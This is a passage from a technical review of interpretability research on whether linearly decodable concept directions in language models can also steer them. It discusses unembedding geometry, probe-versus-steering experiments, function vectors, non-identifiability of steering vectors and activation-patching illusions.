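They then steered LLaMA-2 with the converted directions. Adding the male-to-female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". Each change in log-odds equals αλ_W·Δ, which anyone can calculate from the unembeddings without running the model. The experiment therefore tests the geometry of the unembeddings, not how the model processes text.

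The effect on the most likely word depends on the context. After "Long live the", the top word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. From 0.3 on, the top five words included "lady", "woman" and "women" but not "king". This single example shows that a gain within a pair can be large enough to change the output.

### Objections to the geometry and the definition of a concept

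Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the inner product they estimated. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi object that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they should not. They argue that this inner product makes almost everything nearly orthogonal.

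A short calculation supports them. Using the inverse covariance matrix amounts to *whitening*, a change of coordinates after which the unembeddings have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Take two independently drawn tokens, with their unembeddings centred at zero and covariance matrix Σ. The typical size of their inner product, relative to their average squared length, is

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ,

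where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In d dimensions this ratio is smallest when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and its value is then 1/√d. Whitening therefore brings random tokens as close to right angles, on average, as the number of dimensions allows. In 4,096 dimensions the ratio is about 0.016, whether or not any concepts are causally separable.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as a choice of metric, so a cosine computed after whitening measures an angle under a different inner product. Near-right angles between concepts are therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects their meaning. The same caution applies to the finding in *When Language Representations Interact* that 28 contrasts between languages are largely separable under a causal inner product.

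The exceptions are more informative, because whitening alone would not predict them. The concepts about verbs overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. The objection does not affect the theorems on measurement and intervention or the evidence that differences for one concept are aligned.

Nguyen and Leng (2025) raise a different problem in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, which is that pairs of single tokens cannot define every concept. For example, "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. The theorems can therefore cover a model's choice between the answers TRUE and FALSE, but not whether a plain statement is true. A pair can also be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards.

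Nguyen and Leng propose using the differences between activations on contrasting prompts instead. They scale each difference to length 1, in a chosen metric, and add the scaled differences up. The sum gives the most likely concept direction if the scaled differences scatter around one mean direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions. The method applies to many more concepts, but it defines a concept as a single direction, so the theory no longer proves that this direction exists.

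### What the model's predictions determine

If angles between unembeddings are not determined by a model's predictions, we can ask which properties are. Suppose two models with d dimensions give the same next-token probabilities in every context. Choose d pairs of tokens and stack their unembedding differences as the rows of a matrix D for the first model and D′ for the second. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so

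Dλ(x) = D′λ′(x) for every context x.

If D and D′ are both invertible, then λ′(x) = Bλ(x), where B = D′⁻¹D, so the two models' embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map.

Such a map preserves linear separability and the accuracy of the best linear probe. If the embeddings span all d dimensions, adding v in the first model has the same effect on the probabilities as adding Bv in the second. At the last layer, a model's predictions therefore determine which concepts are separable or decodable and what steering can achieve, but not margins, cosines or the lengths of vectors, including whether a steering vector and its control vectors are equally long.

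*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu et al., 2025) asks whether next-token prediction is enough to learn human-interpretable concepts from data. An identifiability theorem about concepts would have to show that the embedding determines the concepts' probabilities given the context. If the embedding determines the logarithms of these probabilities up to an invertible linear map, a linear probe can compute the log-odds of each concept exactly, so the concept is linearly decodable to the extent that the context reveals it. Such a theorem would not by itself show that any direction is steerable, because the effect of adding a vector to the embedding depends on the unembeddings.

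### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Lee and colleagues object that researchers use the theorems of Park, Jiang and their co-authors to justify claims about layers the theorems do not cover. Both papers define the model by the product of an embedding and an unembedding, which exists only at the last layer. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers.

The clearest experimental results come from the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering for sentiment worked best there and less well towards the end. For six concepts, including hallucination, refusal and truthfulness, both worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. The near-perfect Othello probes read the fourth of seven layers. Nonlinear representations appeared most often at the last layer.

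Lee and colleagues suggest that the different readings can be unified at any layer, because adding a feature's vector to an activation always raises the feature's score. But a higher score is not evidence that the model's output has changed.

The formula for steering does suggest what an extension to earlier layers would need. For a short vector v added at an earlier layer, the log-odds of a pair change by approximately

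αv·JᵀΔ,

where J is now the Jacobian of the map from that layer's activation to the final vector, and Jᵀ is its transpose. If J were the same in every context, parallel differences Δ would give parallel vectors JᵀΔ, and the last-layer result would carry over. But J varies with the context, and Shafran and Geva's best-aligned directions for a concept agreed little from one context to another. Parallel unembedding differences therefore don't guarantee that one vector will steer well from the middle of the network.

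Part of the gap may exist because the final vector only has to determine the next token, so information irrelevant to that token can disappear before the last layer. It may also exist because steering in a middle layer can influence later positions through attention, whereas steering at the last layer only adds fixed amounts to the logits. Neither reason explains why the middle layers should represent the information linearly, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

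Merullo and colleagues studied when linear structure appears by trying to predict the final vector for a relation's object from a middle-layer activation for its subject, using one matrix and offset per relation. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unknown whether frequency causes the linear structure or only accompanies it.

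## Experiments in which readable directions fail or succeed at steering

One can easily construct a network with a direction that a probe reads perfectly but that has no effect on the output. Evidence that trained language models contain information they do not use dates from about 2020. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could read properties such as tense even from networks that did not need them for the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how this affected its behaviour. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's task.

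Elazar and colleagues removed properties by iterative null-space projection. Kumar and colleagues later found that this method also damages other features, so a large effect may partly reflect that damage. More recent experiments add a direction to the activations and observe what the model does.

### Invented entities and code fences

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 on, linear probes distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, with each question scored by a probe trained on the others.

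The difference-in-means vector (the invented mean minus the real mean) separated the two kinds of question equally well. When Galeone and colleagues added this vector to the activations, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

They also built two vectors directly from the unembeddings of words that tend to begin an answer. Their detection vector is the average unembedding of cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris". Their refusal vector contrasts words such as "No" and "cannot" with words such as "Yes". Adding the detection vector at layers 20–25 cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. Because this vector both detected invented entities almost perfectly and steered the model, the title's "failed control" describes the difference-in-means vector but only partly describes this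 one.

The cosine between the detection and refusal vectors was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues found cosines from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. In Gemma, the value was almost the same before and after instruction tuning. They attribute this small positive cosine to how language models learn.

A simpler explanation is that their word lists overlap. Both vectors add the unembedding of "I" and subtract that of "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. The detection vector is the average of five unembeddings minus the average of five others, and the refusal vector does the same with four and four. If all the unembeddings had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the inner product of the two vectors would be 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20 = 0.05. Their lengths would be √(10/25) and √(8/16), so their cosine would be 0.11. Real unembeddings are not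 exactly at right angles, but the shared words alone could produce roughly the value that Galeone and colleagues measured in Gemma.

A single vector both detected and controlled Gemma's output format. When asked for JSON, a text format for structured data, Gemma always wrapped its answer in a code fence, which begins with three backticks. The vector is the unembedding of an opening brace minus that of the backticks. Scores along it separated fenced from unfenced output. Adding it at a strength of 3.5 removed the fence in all 32 test queries, while none of 100 random vectors had any effect.

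Independent methods found different directions. The difference-in-means vector for format was nearly at right angles to the vector that steered format. For invented entities, the cosine between the difference-in-means vector and the refusal vector was −0.06. This cosine is close to zero for both behaviours, although format is easy to steer and fabrication is not, so Galeone and colleagues warn against using it to predict steerability. They suggest checking whether the steering vector also detects the behaviour. The format vector had an AUROC of about 1 and the refusal vector about 0.7, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

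They also tried to improve steering by rotating the detection vector 15 degrees towards the refusal vector. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real entities. The comparison was with no steering, so these results show that the rotated vector steers, but not that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle tested from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80–90%.

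It is also unclear what the perfect probe detected. The length of the entity's input embedding, before the model had computed anything, already distinguished invented from real names with 83% accuracy. The probe may have detected that a name was unfamiliar rather than that the entity did not exist. Galeone and colleagues cite as evidence of a deeper signal that an attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones, but familiarity with the name could explain that too.

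### Paper losses and realised losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a language model represents this difference and whether it affects the model's bets. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 756 prompt pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, and it separated settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts too.

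Steering with this vector barely changed the bets. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by about 7 francs at a strength of +50, but it also rose by about 12 francs at −50. The median change was zero at every strength tested.

They also asked the model to classify each scenario as settled or unsettled. A version of the vector computed from all the pairs had a weak effect in the intended direction. The model classified 14% of scenarios as settled without steering, 20% at +100 and 12% at −100. Some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, so this evidence is only tentative. If the result is replicated, it would suggest that steering with the same concept direction slightly changes how the model classifies a scenario but not how it bets.

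### Correct and incorrect reasoning

Two studies tried to improve a model's reasoning by steering it toward activations that accompany correct answers. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer thousands of medical exam questions ten times each. Liu called a long wrong answer *overthinking* if the model got the same question right in at least six of its ten attempts.

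Overthinking was only modestly decodable. A probe distinguished it from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common kind of error would have scored 66.7%. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper gives 62.3%. A probe trained to distinguish overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5%.

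Liu then tried 29 combinations of vectors, layers and strengths on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Vectors for specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A general vector pointing from incorrect answers to correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

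The interventions were strong enough to have an effect, because 38–56% of the answers changed in the three conditions Liu examined more closely. Steering for refusal with the same code also worked.

The 29 failures are less decisive than their number suggests. Overthinking errors made up 31% of the errors in Liu's training data, or about a tenth of all answers. A vector that corrected a fifth of them without causing new errors would raise accuracy by about two points, which is within the confidence interval. The 29 tests are also not independent evidence, because they mostly used the same questions and related vectors. This weakens Liu's calculation that 29 results near zero would be extraordinarily unlikely if the true effect were at least 2.5 points.

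Some of these errors can be corrected in other ways. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to change each activation differently, using the same labels as for the steering vectors. The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. The gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.025), but it is weak evidence after so many other attempts.

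In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch to write out its whole search for a solution to a number puzzle. The player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and can go back after a dead end. A program can check whether the reasoning is still on course. Early in the search, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. Most of the solution is already written by then, so the high final value is less surprising than it looks.

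The steering vectors were probe weights, differences in means, and vectors optimised directly to make a correct answer more likely. On 256 test problems, the best difference-in-means setting at the attention heads corrected five wrong answers and made four correct answers wrong. The best optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, while the probe vectors applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. For the difference-in-means result, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about −2 to +3 percentage points, so these tests can rule out a large improvement but not a small one. Steering more often during the search changed more answers, mainly for the worse.

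The optimised vectors are the most informative part of this experiment. They were found without a probe, so their failure cannot be explained by a probe picking the wrong direction. Perhaps no single vector improves the reasoning on most problems. Or such a vector may exist, but the optimisation missed it because it raised the probability of a supplied correct answer, while the test required the model to write its own.

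### Different rankings for detection and steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of finding directions at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each layer. For each concept, every method that needed labelled data could use the same 144 examples. Another language model rated how well the steered text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The researchers chose each vector's strength on half of the instructions and scored the vector on the other half.

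The methods in two rows of the table use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoder has separate vectors for reading a feature and for adding it back. The other methods use one vector for both.

| Source of the vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
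| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Main axis of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Training only to make the concept's text likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between detection and steering was about 0.29. The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection and slightly lowered the steering score.

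A single vector can be good at detection and relatively good at steering. Vectors trained jointly for both tasks detected concepts about as well as the probes and scored more than five times as high for steering. Asking the model in the prompt to express the concept scored higher still for steering, at 0.894.

The detection task was easier than the high scores suggest. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so a vector could pick up differences in their writing style as well as the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote difficult negative examples for the tests, which reduces this problem for detection but doesn't remove the style component from a vector used for steering.

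### Successes with truth and Othello

Marks and Tegmark also found that difference-in-means vectors had a larger effect than logistic regression directions when they steered with truth directions, although both kinds of probe generalised well to new statements. They concluded that the difference-in-means approach "better identifies truth directions". The result supports both decodability and steerability for true and false statements, but it also shows that an accurate probe's weights are not necessarily a good steering vector.

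The directions that a trained probe reads do work for steering in a network trained only to predict legal Othello moves from the moves so far. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) edited the network's representation of a square by pushing its activations along the probe directions for "mine" and "yours" while it ran. The network then predicted mostly moves that were legal on the edited board.

This is stronger evidence than a change in the probability of one related word. Changing who owns a piece can make a move legal on a different square, and which moves become legal depends on all the other pieces. The edit changed only the owner, so the later layers must have computed the effect on legal moves. The rules also determine exactly which moves are legal on each edited board, so the test did not depend on another language model's ratings.

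Othello is a favourable case, however, because the network was trained on one task and has to track who owns each piece to predict legal moves reliably, whereas a language model can often predict the next word without using a particular concept.

### Predicting steerability from the output layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposed a way to predict which concepts can be steered. The method uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an activation from an intermediate layer. It then checks whether the correct next word gets the highest score. Billa defines a concept's *linear accessibility* at a layer as the share of prompts for which the correct word scores highest.

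Billa then steered with difference-in-means vectors between prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers, and measured how much the probability of that one answer rose. The main test covered 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, the rank correlation between a concept's peak accessibility across layers and its largest steering effect was 0.86–0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent concept had a peak accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the answer's probability by 0.198. Both values were zero for "ancient" and "modern".

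Concepts with values near zero on both measures account for part of this correlation. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, where only 9 and 12 concepts remain, respectively, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

Trained probes were a much poorer guide to which layer to steer. They were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, however, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised it by 0.113, close to the 0.130 at the best layer.

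A demonstration with whole sentences had a similar result. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a vector from London to Paris made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where accessibility was zero, the same method had no effect.

Accessibility failed to predict steering in some cases. Whether a number is odd or even had an accessibility of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, yet steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The steering vector pointed in the wrong direction. When Billa multiplied it by the unembeddings, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target. For geography, accessibility was highest at the final layer, where steering had almost no effect. The method found the best layer for steering only after Billa excluded the final one.

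Accessibility and the steering effect are also closely related by construction, because both depend on the unembedding of the target word and only a few layers remain after the ones where steering worked best. Their correlation is useful for choosing a layer, but it comes from tasks where the intended behaviour is one particular next word, so it doesn't establish that the method would work for refusal or honesty over a long answer.

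### Why some readable directions steer and others do not

*Output alignment* is the extent to which a vector points towards the unembeddings of the intended words. It explains many of the results, including the success of the format vector, Billa's correlation, and the partial success of the detection vector that Galeone and colleagues built from unembeddings. It also fits Liu's finding that multiplying the overthinking direction by the unembeddings gave no coherent set of words.

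But a vector can steer a model without aligning directly with the output. The Othello vectors, for example, do not correspond to fixed moves. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, difference-in-means vectors scored higher at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 20 (0.297 against 0.178). Yet Billa found zero accessibility up to layer 15 for five groups of factual tasks in the same model's base version. The two results do not contradict each other, because the concepts differed, but they suggest that a vector in an early layer can work by changing what later layers compute. Shafran and Geva's measure of alignment takes those later layers into account.

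The choice of layer explains some failures. Billa made ineffective steering work by changing only the layer. Walsh and Barkett tested just one layer, so another might have worked. Layer choice is a less convincing explanation for why steering failed to improve reasoning, because Liu tried several layers, alone and in combination, and Nwadike and colleagues tried attention heads, the residual stream and other components throughout their model.

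Probes steer worse than difference-in-means vectors, probably because correlated features pull a probe's readout direction away from the encoding direction. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, both methods used the same examples and detected concepts equally well, so missing information in the examples cannot explain the difference. Correlated features can't be the whole explanation, because joint training scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means vectors, and difference-in-means vectors made fabrication worse in Gemma.

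Correlations between a concept and other features can also affect the difference in means. Liu found that 88% of the vectors for particular kinds of error lay along a direction shared by incorrect answers in general. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu concludes that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer. If so, steering along it would disturb correct reasoning as well as errors.

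The intended change may also differ from one input to another. Removing a code fence always means replacing the same first token, whereas correcting a medical answer or an arithmetic search requires a different change each time. A probe can detect signs that many wrong answers share, such as hesitation, without supplying the missing fact or calculation. The failure of the directly optimised vectors supports this explanation, and the small gain from Liu's nonlinear network supports it weakly. But a fixed vector can still work when the required outputs differ. In Othello the legal moves differ from board to board, and steering works because later layers combine the edited square with the rest of the position.

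Steering also depends on whether the unsteered model already behaves differently when the concept changes. It does in the successful cases. The model in Marks and Tegmark's experiments tended to answer TRUE to true statements, and the Othello network predicts different moves when a piece has a different owner. For format, adding an instruction not to use a code fence changed the output from always fenced to never fenced. Copying activations from the unfenced run into a fenced one also removed the fence in all ten attempts.

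The condition was much weaker for invented entities. Gemma usually fabricated answers about them, so there is little reason to expect that moving other activations towards the average for invented entities would make the model refuse. The difference in mean activation between invented entities that the model refused to describe and those it described anyway would be a better candidate for steering.

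In Walsh and Barkett's tests without steering, the models' bets depended on how the prompt described the outcome, but the models bet more after settled losses, the opposite of the human pattern. Within matched pairs, the change along the direction for settled outcomes was almost uncorrelated with the change in the bet (r = 0.07). Changing the concept therefore had no reliable effect on bets for the vector to reproduce.

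If this explanation is right, adding the difference-in-means vector to questions about real entities should make Llama-3.2-1B refuse them. The model refused every question about an invented entity in Galeone and colleagues' tests, so the difference between invented and real entities coincides with the difference between refusing and answering. Galeone and colleagues steered Llama only with a vector built from unembeddings, so they did not test this prediction.

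## Vectors that steer without representing the concept

Adding a vector v to a network's activations can change its behaviour as intended even if v is not how the network represents the concept. For v to be the network's representation, activations must also move along v when the concept changes, and the network must normally rely on this movement to produce the behaviour. A steering test establishes neither, because the experimenter moves the activation directly. In the hand-made network with two coordinates, a direction along which no activation ever varied still steered the output. Researchers have since looked for similar cases in trained language models.

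### Function vectors and the output layer

A language model that has read a few worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, usually continues the pattern. A *function vector* makes it do the task without the examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed each vector as the mean activation on prompts with examples minus the mean on prompts without them. The paper covered 12 tasks, including naming antonyms, plurals and capital cities, in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

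Nadaf tested decodability with the logit lens, which Billa had used to predict where steering works. Decoding succeeded on a prompt if the correct answer was among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens without steering. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model, using a 10% accuracy threshold for both tests.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer at some layer | 58 | 3 |
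| Lens finds it at no layer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected more cases in which the lens worked and steering failed. The three that occurred contradict the paper's claim that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task and model.

The logit lens is a much narrower decoder than a linear probe because it scores each token along one fixed direction, the token's unembedding, while a probe can learn any direction. If a middle layer stores an answer along (0, 1) and later layers move it to (1, 0), the unembedding direction, a linear probe could decode the answer perfectly from the middle layer even though the logit lens finds nothing there. Nadaf also tried a *tuned lens*, which first rescales and shifts each coordinate to resemble the last layer. It recovered 1 of 14 cases (the paper counts 10 elsewhere). Rescaling each coordinate separately can't turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), so this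 check does not rule out a linear code in other directions.

A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, it ranked the correct first letter among its top ten for 91% of new words, compared with 35% for a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Nadaf concludes that the answers in these five cases are encoded nonlinearly. But the paper does not report results for an ordinary linear probe, which might have recovered them too.

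The other five cases are weak evidence that the information is absent. Three concern the colours of objects. The probe was 82–88% accurate on these, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from, so the test can't show whether the activations contain the right colour. Another concerns synonyms, and a probe trained on a few dozen words can hardly predict a synonym that was never an answer in training.

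Some of the cases may also reflect how Nadaf scored the answers. The steering test counted an answer as correct if the right string appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens test used only the first token. With the best settings, the steered base Llama named 88% of capitals correctly, but the lens's accuracy was at most 7.8% at any layer, even after steering. The lens should reproduce the model's next-token scores at the last layer, so a gap this large suggests that the two tests measured different things. Another of the ten cases, naming a word's category in the base Llama, had an average steering accuracy of 8.5%, below the paper's threshold.

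Even without these problems, the lens tests for a particular answer, such as "Paris", rather than the concept the vector could represent. The same function vector works for France and Japan, so it can't encode either capital. At most it encodes the task, and some information of that kind is probably decodable. The vector is a difference in means between prompts with and without examples, and by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a linear probe can detect whether a prompt has examples whenever the population means differ.

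Nadaf likewise interprets function vectors as instructions for a computation. Vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave meaningless tokens when multiplied by the unembeddings, and steering worked best many layers before the lens could decode any answer. The vectors also worked with new wordings of the same task. These results are good evidence that a steering vector need not point towards the words it makes the model produce, but they do not show that a vector can steer a concept that is absent from the activations.

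### Many vectors with the same effect

Behaviour alone cannot pick out one steering vector if others have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small changes. To first order, steering with v changes the logits by αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the downstream map. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then for every number β

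J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv.

Infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, therefore have the same first-order effect as v. In statistical terms, v is not *identifiable*.

The proof needs a nonzero v₀ that the downstream map ignores for every prompt, even though J varies between prompts. A large network may not contain such a vector, because J has one row per token and usually far more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts, but a direction along which activations never vary can still have a large effect on the output. Also, 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions would appear to be ignored in any network as wide as Llama. Shafran and Geva's measurements of output sensitivity are better evidence that many directions have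 little effect, but the proof needs a direction that has no effect.

If behaviour is measured as a single number, v is not unique, even if the model ignores no directions. To first order, the effect on each prompt is linear in v, so requiring another vector to have the same effect on each of 100 prompts gives 100 linear equations in the vector's 4,096 components. The solutions form a space of at least 3,996 dimensions. A score for formality or truthfulness on a set of test prompts therefore leaves most of the vector undetermined.

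Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the steered text. The scores differed from those for v alone by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

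Adding a vector to v can change the model's output a lot even when the trait scores differ this little. Steering Qwen for truthfulness moved the next-token logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118, though the trait scores barely changed. Random vectors usually have little effect on any one trait, so adding one to v would leave the trait score about the same even if only one direction represented the trait.

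The paper presents as reassuring that the logits under v were closer to the logits under v plus a perpendicular vector than to those under a random vector of equal length. But a random vector of equal length is nearly perpendicular to v, so it is about √2 times as far from v as the combined vector is. Length alone would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71 between the two logit distances, and Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47–0.68, so length may not explain the whole difference there.

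Nadaf cites a 2024 result in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, write code. They started with one vector that produced code, then repeatedly used gradient descent to find a new vector that was orthogonal to all the earlier ones but led to similar activations eight layers later.

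A model can have hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors for writing code without having hundreds of representations of code. Suppose the behaviour depends, to first order, on a single direction a. The squared cosines between a and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors have equal cosines with a, each cosine can be as large as 1/√800, or 0.035, slightly more than the typical 0.022 for a random vector in 2,048 dimensions. Vectors so weakly aligned with a must be long to work. The original vector had a length of 7 and the new ones about 20. When the experimenter shortened some of the new vectors to 7, the model stopped writing code.

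One direction and a first-order effect do not fully explain these results. If several vectors have equal first-order effects, their average should have the same effect, but adding the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal. Lengthening such averages made the model write code again. The effect therefore depends on length in a way that the first-order formula does not capture, and a large set of successful vectors does not show how many directions the model uses.

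Identifying a unique steering vector for a concept requires further assumptions about how activations encode concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proposes a method that uses such assumptions to recover steering vectors without labelled examples. Its identifiability guarantee depends on whether those assumptions hold for the model.

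### A test with sparse autoencoders

If a steering vector represents a concept, we might expect a sparse autoencoder to break it down into features that include one for that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested this prediction at five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using four steering methods and 950 concepts, some of them from the benchmark of Wu, Arora and colleagues. The matching feature was among the top 20 features for at most 0.4% of concepts. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

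Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the autoencoder's features for their concepts. Vectors computed without gradient descent appeared more similar to the autoencoder's features, but mostly to those for formatting and syntax. This is evidence against inferring a vector's meaning from its effect, because a vector for a topic may also contain the style of the examples used to compute it.

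But the result depends on the autoencoder having a suitable feature and on the experimenter choosing the right one, so it does not show that the model lacks linear representations of these concepts. In the benchmark of Wu, Arora and colleagues, features chosen by their descriptions were much worse at detecting concepts than features chosen for how well they detected them. A concept might also be spread over several features, each contributing only a small part of the steering vector.

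*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) raises another, more technical problem. A sparse autoencoder learns to decompose activations, but a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. Suppose a feature switches on when its score exceeds 2, and its score averages 3 with the concept and 1.5 without it. The feature responds to the concept in typical activations, but the difference vector scores only 1.5, so the feature stays off. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also allow only nonnegative feature strengths, so they cannot directly express that a vector reduces a feature.

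A positive control would make the null result more informative. For example, an experimenter could build vectors from known autoencoder features, add realistic noise and check how often the test recovers the right feature. If the test usually succeeded, its failure on steering vectors would be strong evidence that they differ from those features.

### Dormant pathways

So far, the experimenter has added the same vector to every input. *Subspace activation patching* instead copies one component of an activation from another input. If v has length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, the patched activation is

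h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

The patch tests reading and steering at once, because v determines both the size and the direction of the change to the activation. If the patch changes the output on B to match the concept's value on A, one might conclude that v carries the concept.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this inference can fail. A *disconnected* direction distinguishes input A from input B but doesn't affect the output. A *dormant* direction can change the output but has the same score on both inputs. Their sum, rescaled to length 1, passes the patching test.

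The earlier network, with activation (My, 0) and output h₂, is an example. Patching from a true statement, (M, 0), to a false one, (−M, 0), along (1, 1)/√2 produces (0, M). The output rises from 0 to M, as if the network used truth to compute it. Patching in the other direction lowers the output to −M. But copying the whole activation would leave the output at 0.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in the network's MLP layers, which expand an activation into a longer vector and then project it back. Many directions in the longer vector have no effect at all on the result of this projection. They looked for an illusion in a task where a language model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their search identified a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to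 the task.

The same mechanism may explain why a small change to a layer's weights can alter a model's answers about a fact even if the fact doesn't appear to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway.

They still accept patching in some cases. In the name task, they also found a direction they consider faithful, at a location where earlier analysis had traced the information, and they checked its role with further experiments. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside MLP layers.

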